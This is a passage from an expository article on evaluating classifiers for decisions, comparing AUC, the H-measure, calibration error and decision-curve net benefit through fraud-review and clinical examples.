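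| Frauds in the top 2,000 | 200 | about 119 |
| Payoff from 2,000 reviews | $20,000 | about $3,800 |

Q is better up to about 1,100 reviews, where the two curves cross, and P is better beyond that. With no limit on reviews, the company would do 2,000 with P or 100 with Q, and P would earn only $1,000 more. At $40 a review, P would be useless, because even in its top 2,000 only one case in ten is a fraud, while Q would still earn $16,000. The company can't use AUC to decide which model to buy, because AUC depends on neither the capacity nor the cost.

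AUC corresponds to a guess that every number of reviews from none to all is equally likely. Hand (2009) notes in *Measuring classifier performance* that average recall is then π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC. That is 90% for P and 74.5% for Q, or 180 frauds against 149. P has the higher average because 89% of those equally likely numbers are above 1,100. This average isn't useful to a team that will never do more than 500 reviews.

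If one model's curve is above the other's everywhere, that model is at least as good at every capacity and cost, and AUC ranks the two correctly. But Hand expects curves to cross often, because people mostly compare models of similar quality, and cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets.

### Hand's objection

The problem with crossing curves was well known by 2009, when Hand raised a different objection. It concerns people who could act on any number of cases and use AUC because they don't yet know how large the losses from errors will be.

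1. How much worse a miss is than a false alarm depends on the problem, not on the model. Whatever someone believes about the cost ratio c, they should believe it for every model they compare.
2. Someone who knows c will choose the threshold with the least regret.
3. Someone who doesn't know c can give each possible value a weight and average the regret over them.
4. Each value of c has its own best threshold, so weights on thresholds are also weights on c. The conversion from one to the other differs between models, because their scores differ.
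5. If the weight on each threshold is the share of the model's own scores that fall there, the average regret is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

Comparing models by AUC therefore amounts to comparing their average regret using a different set of weights on c for each model. Hand likens this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

The weights can differ widely between models. Suppose P and Q both give correct probabilities. P gives 10% to its top 2,000 cases and zero to the rest, so its AUC puts 20% of the weight on a cost ratio of 10%, which means a $20 review, and 80% on free reviews. Q gives 100% to its top 100 cases and about 1% to the other 9,900, so its AUC puts 1% of the weight on a $200 review and 99% on a $2 review. Average regret is 0.0036 for P and 0.0098 for Q. Dividing each by 2π(1 − π), which is 0.0392, and subtracting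 the result from 1 gives the AUCs of 0.91 and 0.75. Neither AUC puts any weight on a $10 review, which is what the company pays.

### The reply and what remains

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept the algebra but reject the assumption that users choose the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on test data may not be the best on new cases. They derive AUC in another way. Every value of c between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the user picks a case at random and takes its score as the threshold, whatever c is. With the costs scaled to add up to 2, so that the loss is comparable to an error rate, the expected loss is

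2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2

The weights on c are now the same for every model, so the objection that models are measured by different standards no longer applies. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) adds that expected loss is also a linear function of AUC when costs determine the share of cases users flag.

However, a random threshold makes little sense for a fraud team. The team could review any number of transactions from none to all 10,000, and would review about 5,000 on average. The formula gives an expected loss of 48.4% for P and 49.0% for Q, whereas reviewing nothing would be wrong only 2% of the time. Flach and colleagues are right that people set thresholds badly, but people usually choose one fairly close to a sensible value.

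In their 2013 paper, Hand and Anagnostopoulos concede that AUC is coherent for screening, where a clinic can examine only a certain share of people. A patient with a 91% probability of disease may then be examined under one model but not another, depending on how other patients score. But if the clinic knows the share, it can count the cases each model finds. If it doesn't, using AUC assumes that the clinic is as likely to examine almost nobody as almost everybody. They also restate the original objection without referring to misclassification costs, arguing that someone who acts above a probability threshold, whatever the reason for choosing it, should consider the same thresholds plausible for every model.

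*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that the two sides are describing the same average, because weighting thresholds by a model's own scores gives equal weight to every share of cases acted on. AUC is therefore consistent when the user is unsure what share of cases they will act on, but not when they are unsure of the cost. Even then, it suits only users who have no idea whether their capacity will be 1% or 99% of cases, and few users can be that unsure. AUC is still the probability of ranking two cases correctly, which Flach and colleagues point out was never in dispute.

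### The H-measure

Hand's remedy is to fix the weights on c before looking at any model. The H-measure is

H = 1 − L/L_max

where L is the model's average regret at the best threshold for each c, and L_max is the same average for a model with no information, which can only act on every case or on none. H is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Hand would prefer the weights to come from someone who knows the problem, but proposes 6c(1 − c) as a default so that different researchers get the same number. This curve, a Beta(2, 2) distribution, peaks at c = 1/2 and falls to zero at both ends.

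H and AUC can rank models differently on real data. Hand fitted two models to a small set of bank customers, one using facts such as age and number of children and the other using home value and monthly outgoings. The second had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are weak and the gaps are small, so the example does not show that the two measures often differ by much.

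*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) lists as an advantage of H that it is a linear function of total cost and so ranks models as cost does. But that cost is an average over the chosen weights, and the default weights can be far from a user's own. With the default weights, H is 0.02 for P and 0.50 for Q. Q is far ahead because the default centres on a $100 review and puts less than 1% of the weight on reviews of $10 or less. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) moved the peak of the weights to the base rate, since people usually consider it worse to miss a rare case than to raise a false alarm. But the new weights fall slowly from that peak, so the average cost ratio is still about a third, or a $68 review, and H is 0.11 for P and 0.49 for Q. P nevertheless earns more when reviews cost $10 each and there is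 no limit on how many can be done. A company that knows its costs should therefore calculate the payoff directly.

Flach and colleagues regard H as a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and consider its default weights at least as arbitrary as equal weights. They would also average over costs and base rate together, which makes sense if the future base rate is uncertain too. Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily say how spread out a Beta distribution should be, and would rather ask them for the lowest and highest plausible cost ratios.

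H is also limited, like AUC, because it depends only on the order of the cases. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) shows that H equals a rescaled, weighted Brier score when a model's probabilities are right, but that only the weighted Brier score gets worse when they are wrong. If P gave its top 2,000 cases a probability of 4% instead of 10%, its AUC and H would stay the same, but a company following the 5% rule would review nothing and forgo $20,000.

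## Calibration and its effect on decisions

The 5% rule works only with calibrated probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for every probability p it assigns, a share p of the cases given that probability turn out positive.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define it as

ECE = Σ (n_i / T) × |q_i − m_i / n_i|

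where T is the number of cases, n_i is the number that received the probability q_i, and m_i is the number of those that were positive. ECE is thus the average gap between stated and observed frequencies.

Most models give almost every case a slightly different probability, so researchers sort the cases into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average probability in each bin with the observed rate of the outcome. Binning can hide large errors when the outcome is rare. Suppose a model gives a 6% probability of fraud to 1,000 payments of which 3% are fraudulent, and 4% to another 1,000 of which 8% are fraudulent. The gaps are 3 and 4 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 3.5 points. But both groups belong in the bin from 0 to 10%, where the average probability is 5% and the fraud rate is 5.5%, so the binned ECE is only half a point.

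Calibration differs from discrimination, which is the ranking ability that AUC measures, and from sharpness, which is how far the probabilities spread from the base rate towards 0 and 1.

### The right order with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a model's fraud estimate for every payment is double the true probability. This doesn't change the order of the payments, so AUC and precision at k stay the same. But 1,000 payments with a true fraud rate of 3% get a stated probability of 6%, so the company reviews them all. The reviews cost $10,000 and catch 30 frauds, which saves $6,000, so the company loses $4,000.

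Another model halves every probability, which also leaves the ranking unchanged. It assigns a 4% probability of fraud to 1,000 payments with a true fraud rate of 8%, so the company does not review them. Reviewing them would have cost $10,000 and saved $16,000, so the company forgoes a net $6,000.

An error in a probability costs money only if the threshold lies between the stated value and the true one. Overstating 3% as 6% costs $4 per payment, while the larger error of overstating 20% as 40% costs nothing, because the company would review those payments anyway. Hu and Wu give a similar example with umbrellas. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days, when the true frequency is 20%, and a 60% chance on the other half, when it is 80%. The ECE is 0.2, yet someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% would make the same choices with the correct figures.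 ECE does not depend on the threshold, and *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* proves that it cannot rank models by payoff.

### Calibrated but worthless

A model that gives every payment a 2% probability of fraud is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 2% of the payments are fraudulent. But 2% is below the threshold, so the company reviews nothing and earns nothing. The versions of models P and Q with correct probabilities, from the previous section, are also perfectly calibrated, and the company earns $20,000 with P and $19,000 with Q.

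If the model is calibrated, the 5% rule earns at least as much as reviewing every payment or reviewing none. When 8% of the payments marked 8% are fraudulent, reviewing that group is profitable, and when 3% of those marked 3% are fraudulent, skipping that group avoids a loss. The rule therefore picks the better action for every group. How much more it earns depends on how well the model separates fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

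*Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) compares a statistical model of Italian league football matches with the betting market's final odds. The two had almost the same ECE for home wins. A calibrated forecaster has a calibration slope of 1, while a slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. The slope was 0.995 for the model and 1.103 for the market, so the model was slightly better on this measure. But the market's forecasts were much sharper and better overall.

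### A test with basketball bets

Choosing a model by its calibration alone would therefore be risky. Still, calibration might be a better criterion than accuracy, particularly in betting. A bet is profitable on average only if the true probability of winning is higher than the probability implied by the odds, so a bettor needs good probability estimates. A model can be accurate by picking favourites, but the odds already reflect that favourites are likely to win.

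Walsh and Joshi (2024), in *Machine learning for sports betting*, compared choosing models by calibration with choosing them by accuracy. They trained models on several seasons of NBA basketball data, then simulated bets on a single season at published odds. The average return was +34.69% when they chose models by calibration, compared with −35.17% when they chose by accuracy. The best returns were +36.93% and +5.56% respectively. They conclude that calibration matters more than accuracy in sports betting "or any probabilistic decision-making problem".

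The gap is large, but bets on one season of one sport are weak evidence for such a broad claim. When models were chosen by calibration, the average return was only about two percentage points below the best, which suggests that the chosen models placed many of the same bets. If so, the repeated experiments add little evidence, and the results could largely reflect luck in that season. A return of 35% against bookmakers is also high enough that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

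Results from other sports are less favourable to calibration. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports bets by four AI agents on the tournament's 104 matches. Gemini was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.068, but Grok, at 0.097, had the best return (+10.3%). Claude had the worst calibration (0.116) and the worst return (−18.1%). The agents mostly picked the same winners, and the paper attributes the differences in return to how much they staked and whether they took account of the odds. This shows that stakes can matter more than calibration, though four agents and one tournament are too few to show that calibration is unimportant.

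*A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) compared two staking rules on 280 matches. Its model returned 1.4% when every winning bet paid the same amount, and 1.0% under the Kelly criterion, which stakes more when the expected advantage is larger. The model was less well calibrated than the market it beat, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.022 against 0.013. The profits depended on very few matches. The equal-payout return would have been negative without the best six, and the Kelly return would have been negative without the best two. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a group of language models with lower ECE lost more money than a group with higher ECE. *JockeyBench* (2026) found that models were overconfident about the horses they chose to back.

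Calibration is probably useful for choosing between models that discriminate about equally well, but it can mislead when they don't. For example, a model that gives every home team the league's average chance of a home win is well calibrated, but anyone who used it to bet would back every weak home team at long odds.

### Tuning the threshold instead

A company with a miscalibrated model can keep the model's probabilities and choose the threshold that would have earned the most on past payments. Flores and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that this amounts to recalibrating the model. If the model doubles every probability, the past payoff will be highest at a threshold of about 10%, because a predicted 10% corresponds to a true 5%. The company would then review the same payments as if it had halved all the probabilities and kept the 5% threshold.

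Recalibration usually means fitting a curve that converts the stated probabilities into observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, while isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Neither method reorders the cases, though isotonic regression can create ties. Tuning a threshold doesn't reorder them either, so none of these methods can correct a wrong ranking. The earlier model gave 6% to 1,000 payments with a 3% fraud rate and 4% to 1,000 with an 8% fraud rate. With a threshold below 4%, the company reviews both groups and earns $2,000. With a threshold between 4% and 6%, it reviews only the group with less fraud and loses $4,000. Correcting each group's probability separately would reverse their order, and the company could then earn $6,000 by reviewing only the group with more fraud.

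Tuning the threshold can also fail when there is too little data. The company has to find out whether the payments marked 10% have a fraud rate above or below 5%. Among 200 such payments, it would expect 8 frauds if the rate were 4% and 12 if it were 6%, but chance typically moves the count by about 3. With so few cases, the threshold that works best on past data may be far from the best one for future payments.

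Another difficulty is that populations change. Flores and colleagues assume that the base rate is the same in testing and in use. If fraud becomes half as common at every score, a payment marked 10% now has a 2.5% chance of being fraudulent. The threshold should then be 20%, and a company that stays at 10% will do many unprofitable reviews. Recalibrated probabilities also go out of date, but a company that knows the new base rate can correct them immediately. A company that has only a tuned threshold must wait for new cases, because it doesn't know what the other scores mean.

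Finally, a tuned threshold suits only one set of costs. A second company that pays $40 for a review needs to act once the true probability reaches 20%. It can't work out the matching score from the first company's threshold, so it has to repeat the search with its own costs. After one good recalibration, both companies could use the same model.

### What resampling does to probabilities

Developers sometimes cause miscalibration themselves by changing the training data. When positive cases are rare, they often balance the data so that half of the cases are positive. Random undersampling discards negative cases, and random oversampling duplicates positive ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial positive cases by interpolating between similar real ones. The model then learns a base rate of 50%, so its probabilities are much too high for the real population.

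In the simplest case, balancing multiplies the odds of a positive by (1 − π)/π, where π is the true base rate. For the payment company this factor is 49. A payment with a 1% chance of fraud has odds of 1 to 99, which become 49 to 99, or a probability of 33%. If the company applied the 5% rule to these figures, it would review every payment with a true probability above 0.11%. With a 50% threshold, it would review those with a true probability above 2%, which is both the base rate and the threshold that balanced accuracy implies.

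van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, measured the effect on data from 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. They fitted logistic regression models, a standard way of estimating probabilities, with and without resampling. AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 in every case. Without resampling, the probabilities were about right on average. With it, the odds of cancer were 3.7 to 4.5 times too high, close to the factor of 4.2 that the simple formula predicts.

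At a threshold of 50%, the original models found only about 30% of the malignant tumours, while the resampled ones found around 70%. But the original models did equally well once the researchers lowered the threshold to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. For a doctor who wanted to refer patients to a specialist at a risk of 30% or more, following the resampled models was worse than referring nobody.

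The same study included simulations in which as few as 1% of cases were positive. At that base rate, resampling typically made the predicted odds at least 90 times too high. Lowering all the odds to compensate corrected them on average, but resampling never improved the median AUC, so it had no benefit. Undersampling often made AUC worse. With 2,500 cases and a 1% base rate, it leaves about 25 positive and 25 negative cases to learn from.

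To test whether resampling helps models more complex than logistic regression, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained several kinds of model on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Resampling lowered AUC by 0.002 to 0.01 and raised the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, by 0.029 to 0.080. Since the models ranked patients almost as well as before, most of the increase in the Brier score must come from worse calibration.

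In one exception, undersampling raised AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 for a model that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. That might appeal to a team with fixed capacity, which needs only a ranking. But the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends more on the top of the list, fell from 0.22 to 0.19. Andersen and colleagues resampled only to equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and milder resampling may do less damage.

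*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method's history, describes similar findings from 1,566 models trained on four health databases. It also reports simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration could not always repair the damage. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) is more favourable to SMOTE. In its tests of two tree-based methods on five public datasets, SMOTE raised ECE by only 0.009, and the paper concludes that the improvements in discrimination usually outweigh this. Undersampling did far more harm, raising ECE from 0.008 to 0.395 on a dataset with 70 negative cases for every positive one. The paper attributes this mainly to the small training sets, but it also finds that a simple correction for the changed base rate restores calibration after undersampling, which suggests that the base rate is the main cause. The same correction doesn't work for SMOTE,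 because artificial cases also change what a typical positive case looks like.

The two 2026 studies have conflicting results on whether SMOTE improves discrimination, and the clinical one covers more datasets and more kinds of model. Even if SMOTE helps some models, their developers should recalibrate them on data with the real base rate before anyone applies a cost-based threshold.

### Who should set the threshold

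In *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), the biostatistician Frank Harrell attributes resampling to the mistake of asking for a class when one needs a probability. The most accurate classifier for a rare disease may label everyone healthy, so developers discard good data until the classifier looks more sensible. They don't need to discard data for a model that estimates probabilities.

Harrell's main argument is that a developer who supplies only the class has already chosen the costs of the two errors for every user, because the best threshold depends on those costs. Harrell writes that classification "usurps the decision maker in specifying costs of wrong decisions". If the costs change, someone has to rebuild the rule. With a probability, users also know how likely they are to be wrong. If a doctor decides not to treat a patient with a 10% chance of disease, there is a 10% chance that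 the decision is wrong.

Harrell argues that many medical decisions are not yes-or-no choices, though doctors often object that they have to make one in the end. When the probability is 40%, the best choice may be another test. A doctor can start a drug at a low dose and change it later, and even an irreversible operation can often wait. When a yes-or-no choice is necessary, the doctor and patient should make it when they know what is at stake. Harrell accepts classifiers for tasks such as reading printed letters, where there is one right answer, the model nearly always gives it a probability close to 1, and the user has no time to consider close calls.

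Some users need a yes-or-no answer even when the outcome is uncertain. A payment system, for example, has to approve or block a transaction at once, with nobody present to consider a probability. This is compatible with Harrell's position, because the company can set the threshold beforehand from its own costs and change it when a review becomes more expensive. The argument is harder to apply to a smoke alarm, because the owner has no cost figures and doesn't want to supply any. The manufacturer has to choose a threshold, though it could offer more than one setting.

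The argument also depends on calibration. If a company applied its own 5% threshold to the model that doubles every probability, it could do worse than a company that accepted yes-or-no predictions from a developer who had tuned the threshold for similar costs.

### Calibration for users with unknown costs

A developer who publishes probabilities usually can't know what every user will do with them. Recent computer science research therefore defines calibration by what it guarantees to users who treat the probabilities as correct.

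Hu and Wu propose the calibration decision loss, or CDL. For a single decision problem, they calculate the average payoff of a user who trusts the stated probabilities, and then the payoff after replacing each probability with the observed frequency. The difference is what miscalibration costs that user. CDL is the largest such difference over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, so if it is small, no user can gain much from recalibration. Hu and Wu prove that

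ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

ECE therefore gives an upper limit on the loss, though often a loose one. For the 1,000 payments marked 6% instead of 3%, ECE is 0.03. The company's payoffs span $200, from −$10 to +$190, so miscalibration can cost it at most 2 × 0.03 × $200 = $12 per payment, compared with the actual loss of $4.

The guarantee covers every user, but it is hard to check. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that estimating CDL takes many samples and that CDL, like ECE, is discontinuous. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always gives 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead gives 50.1% on the days when it will rain and 49.9% on the others, the forecasts barely change and become slightly more informative, but ECE jumps from 0 to almost 0.5. A newer measure, cutoff calibration error, needs fewer samples, but it counts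 only what users could have gained from adjustments that keep the probabilities in the same order. It would not count the full $6,000 that the company could earn by reversing the two misranked groups of payments.

In *U-Calibration* (2023), Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues propose a less demanding measure. It compares each user's payoff with what that user would have earned from a constant forecast of the base rate, and takes the largest shortfall over all users with bounded payoffs. If this shortfall is close to zero, nobody who trusts the forecasts does much worse than with the better default policy. The payment company, for example, would not lose much money compared with reviewing nothing. They show that a good Brier score alone cannot guarantee this to every user. They also give a procedure that reduces the average shortfall over T forecasts in proportion to 1/√T, even if an adversary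 chooses the outcomes. No procedure can reduce ECE that quickly in the worst case, although Hu and Wu later came close to the same rate for CDL.

A drawback of this test is that a forecaster can pass it while giving very poor probabilities. Hu and Wu describe one who forecasts 25% for cases that are never positive and 75% for cases that always are. A company with a 5% threshold would review every case, and half of the reviews would be wasted. But it would also have reviewed every case if the forecast had been a constant 50%, so its shortfall is zero.

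Full calibration becomes impractical with many classes, such as a long list of skin diseases, because each combination of probabilities needs its own check and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, avoid this by first specifying a set of users, such as all those who choose between at most K actions. Decision calibration, as they define it, requires the average loss a user calculates from the probabilities to equal the average loss the user actually incurs. This must hold for every user in the set and every decision rule that would be best for some user in the set.

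Each of these users then knows that choosing actions based on their own losses is at least as good, on average, as choosing as any other user in the set would. They can also calculate their average loss in advance, which helps a hospital that never learns some patients' outcomes. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes. In tests on images of skin lesions and everyday photographs, recalibrating models in this way led to better decisions than existing methods did. However, the guarantees cover only users in the set and hold only on average over the whole population, so the probabilities could still be badly wrong for a clinic's older patients.

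In practice, all these guarantees hold only up to some tolerance. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* points out that this makes them unsuitable for ranking models. If two fraud models could each gain at most $1 per payment from recalibration, either could still be the more profitable one.

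## Net benefit and decision curves

The payment company can compare its models in dollars because it knows what a fraud and a review cost. Doctors can rarely put a dollar value on an early diagnosis or a needless operation, but they can often say how many needless operations they would accept to find one cancer. That ratio is enough to calculate a model's net benefit, which measures its payoff in a unit other than dollars.

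### From the payoff table to net benefit

Compared with doing nothing, each true positive gains b and each false positive loses h. Cases that the user leaves alone gain and lose nothing. The average payoff over n cases is therefore

(b × TP − h × FP) / n

Dividing by b turns dollars into true positives:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × h/b

The threshold supplies the last term. Since c = h/(h + b), the ratio h/b equals c/(1 − c), which is the odds at the threshold. So

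net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × c/(1 − c)

At the company's 5% threshold the odds are 5/95, or 1/19, and the two fraud models score

A: 0.0080 − 0.0020/19 = 0.0079

B: 0.0160 − 0.0840/19 = 0.0116

B's score means it is worth as much as a model that finds about 116 frauds in 10,000 transactions and raises no false alarms. Each of these net true positives is worth $190, so B earns $22,000 and A, with about 79 of them, earns $15,000, the same payoffs as before.

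The threshold determines which cases the user acts on, and it also reflects how the user weighs a missed case against a false alarm. Someone who acts on a 5% chance of fraud, for example, accepts up to 19 false alarms for each fraud caught. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%. For this doctor, missing a cancer is nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

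### Drawing and reading a decision curve

Different doctors have different thresholds, so in 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed plotting net benefit against the threshold, which gives a decision curve. To draw one, one picks a threshold, counts the true and false positives from treating everyone whose predicted risk is at or above it, calculates net benefit, and repeats this for the other thresholds.

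The plot also needs reference lines for treating nobody and treating everybody. The net benefit of treating nobody is always zero. The net benefit of treating everybody is π − (1 − π) × c/(1 − c), where π is the base rate and c is the threshold. This line starts at the base rate, falls as the threshold rises, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the base rate. A perfect model would produce a flat line at π.

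Models A and B output only flags, so their counts of true and false positives stay the same at every threshold and only the exchange rate changes. The table gives net benefit as net frauds caught per 10,000 transactions.

| Threshold | Review cost | Model A | Model B | Review everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $2 | 80 | 152 | 101 |
| 5% | $10 | 79 | 116 | −316 |
| 10% | $20 | 78 | 67 | −889 |
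| 20% | $40 | 75 | −50 | −2,250 |

The policy with the highest curve at a given threshold is best for a user with that threshold. B is best between about 0.4% and 8.9%, and A is best from there up to 80%. Heights at different thresholds can't be compared in money terms, because the value of a net fraud changes with the threshold. It is $190 when a review costs $10 and $160 when it costs $40.

When a model supplies probabilities, the payments it flags also change with the threshold. In the correctly calibrated versions of the models from the section on ranking, P gives 2,000 payments a 10% chance of fraud and the rest none, while Q gives 100 frauds a 100% chance and every other payment about 1%. At a threshold of 5%, P has a net benefit of 0.0105 and Q has 0.0100. The curves cross at 5.3%. Above 10%, P flags nothing and its net benefit is zero, while Q stays at 0.0100.

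P is the slightly better choice for a company that is sure its review cost is $10. If the cost could easily rise to $15, Q is safer. In medicine, different patients may have thresholds on either side of a crossing, in which case no single model is best for all of them. If a model has the highest net benefit at all reasonable thresholds, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg advise using it whatever a patient's preferences. If it is best over only part of that range, they would usually call its benefit unproven, or limited to settings where that part applies.

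They also warn against the common mistake of concluding that patients should be treated above 30% or 40% because a model does best between those thresholds. The threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of treatment, and the curve only helps to decide whether to use the model.

### Why a curve drops below a default

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison with the two defaults to two checks. A model beats treating nobody if the share of positives among the patients it flags is above the threshold. It beats treating everybody if the share of positives among the patients it doesn't flag is below the threshold. Frauds make up 16% of the payments B flags, so B beats reviewing nothing at a threshold of 5% but not at 20%. They make up 0.4% of the payments it doesn't flag, so it beats reviewing everything at both thresholds.

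The first check follows from another way of writing net benefit:

net benefit = s × (v − c) / (1 − c)

where s is the share of cases flagged and v is the share of those that are positive. For B at 5%, this is 0.1 × 0.11/0.95, or 0.0116 again.

The checks also show which default is likely to outperform a miscalibrated model. A model that overstates risk can do worse than treating nobody, most often at thresholds above the base rate, while one that understates risk can do worse than treating everybody, most often at thresholds below it. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg cite a study in which Nam and colleagues tested a prostate cancer model. The model understated risk, and its net benefit was lower than that of doing a biopsy on every man at elevated risk.

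### Peirce's profit and the value of a forecast

The formula itself goes back to the argument over Finley's tornadoes. As *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* sets out, Peirce gave the average profit per prediction in 1884 as

(profit × TP − loss × FP) / N

and dividing by the profit gives net benefit. Rousson and Zumbrunn note that Peirce called this the "utility of the method" and kept it separate from the "science of the method", which was the score of 0.52.

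Peirce's version needs figures for profit and loss, while the later method needs only a range of thresholds. Vickers and Elkin wanted it to be less unwieldy than a full decision analysis but more relevant to patients than AUC. Their method became very popular. Piovani, Sokou and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*, found more than 3,400 PubMed results for "decision curve analysis" for 2022 alone.

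Weather forecasters arrived at nearly the same quantity by way of the cost-loss model. Richardson starts from the expense of the better default policy, which is the smaller of C (always protect) and πL (never protect). With perfect foresight the expense would be πC. Relative economic value is the share of the gap between these two that a forecast closes. In terms of net benefit (NB), it is

V = (NB − D) / (π − D)

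where D is the net benefit of the better default.

For the payment company at $10 a review, the better default is to review nothing, so D is zero and V is NB/π. V is 39% for A and 58% for B, which matches their shares of the $38,000 the company would earn with perfect foresight. At $2 a review, the better default is to review everything, and D is 0.0101. V is then 51% for B and −21% for A, because the company would earn less by using A than by reviewing everything.

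The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts rates its own forecasts on this scale. In its *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, a score of 0 means a forecast is no better than knowing the climate, and 1 means perfect knowledge of the weather. A user who knows how much money perfect forecasts would save can multiply that amount by the score to get the forecast's value in money.

Medical researchers sometimes divide net benefit by the base rate, so that the maximum is 1 in every population. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that data scientists may find this convenient, but that decision scientists object because how common a disease is affects how much good a model can do. Both versions rank models identically on the same data. The unscaled version is more useful for deciding whether a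 model is worth the effort of using it, because when a disease is rare, a model can achieve half the maximum benefit and still do little good.

### Good ranking with little benefit

*An interpretable machine learning model for predicting central lymph node metastasis* presents a model that predicts whether early thyroid cancer has spread to lymph nodes in the neck, to help surgeons decide whether to remove them. The AUC was 0.812 in internal validation and 0.800 in 50 patients from an outside group, which most readers would consider good. The paper concludes that the model "substantially outperformed" both operating on everybody and operating on nobody at thresholds between 10% and 50%. But at 20%, the only threshold for which the paper gives figures, the net benefit was 0.30 for the model and 0.31 for operating on everybody.

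So a surgeon with a threshold of 20% would have done slightly better without the model. By Hoessly's second check, more than a fifth of the patients whom the model would have spared the operation had cancer in their lymph nodes. The figures imply a base rate of about 45%, and a perfect model would have had a net benefit equal to the base rate, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

A small gain in net benefit can still matter. Van Calster and colleagues analyse ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its AUC was 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumours. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. That is a gain of only about one net true positive per 100 women.

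At this threshold, though, one true positive is worth nine false positives, so the same gain is equivalent to sparing roughly ten in 100 women an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any more cancers. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg recommend this second unit when the usual practice is to treat everybody. Changing the unit never changes which model is better, but Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that it can make a difference between models visible on a graph.

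A model with a low AUC can also have a positive net benefit. Salim and Ibrahim (2026), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, used records of 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, 11% of which led to readmission within 30 days. Their model's AUC was only 0.664, yet they report a positive net benefit at the relevant thresholds. When the threshold equals the base rate, treating everybody and treating nobody both have a net benefit of zero, so a calibrated model with any information at that threshold can do better than either. The further the threshold is from the base rate, the larger the gap between these two defaults, and the more informative a model must be to improve on the better one, as with the thyroid model, where the threshold was 20% and the base rate was 45%.

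Van Calster and colleagues say that no value of AUC marks a model as useful.

### Whose threshold?

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg answer the objection that nobody knows the right threshold by arguing that a model would then be useless for decisions anyway. If a patient's predicted risk is 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, the doctor still doesn't know what to do.

Trial results sometimes help set the threshold. Suppose a drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. Its expected benefit equals its expected harm for someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so the threshold is 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

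More often, researchers ask clinicians what threshold they would use. For ADNEX, discussions with doctors from several countries produced a range of thresholds from 5% to 40%. A doctor who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer treated, compared with one and a half at 40%. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both defaults throughout this range, so the doctors could agree to use it without agreeing on a threshold.

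Patients also differ in the level of risk at which they would want a biopsy. One with young children may want a biopsy at a risk of 3%, while an older one who dislikes invasive procedures may prefer to wait. A decision curve works for both if their thresholds fall within the plotted range and the model is best at both thresholds. It is harder to use when someone wants a single number. Piovani and colleagues describe the area under the curve as a measure of a model's overall usefulness, but the area gives every threshold in the range equal weight and adds up net true positives that different people value differently.

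Researchers who choose the range of thresholds after seeing the curve can leave out those at which their model does badly. Hoessly warns that net benefit is arbitrary when the threshold has no connection to the real harms and benefits of a specific action.

### Small gains and small samples

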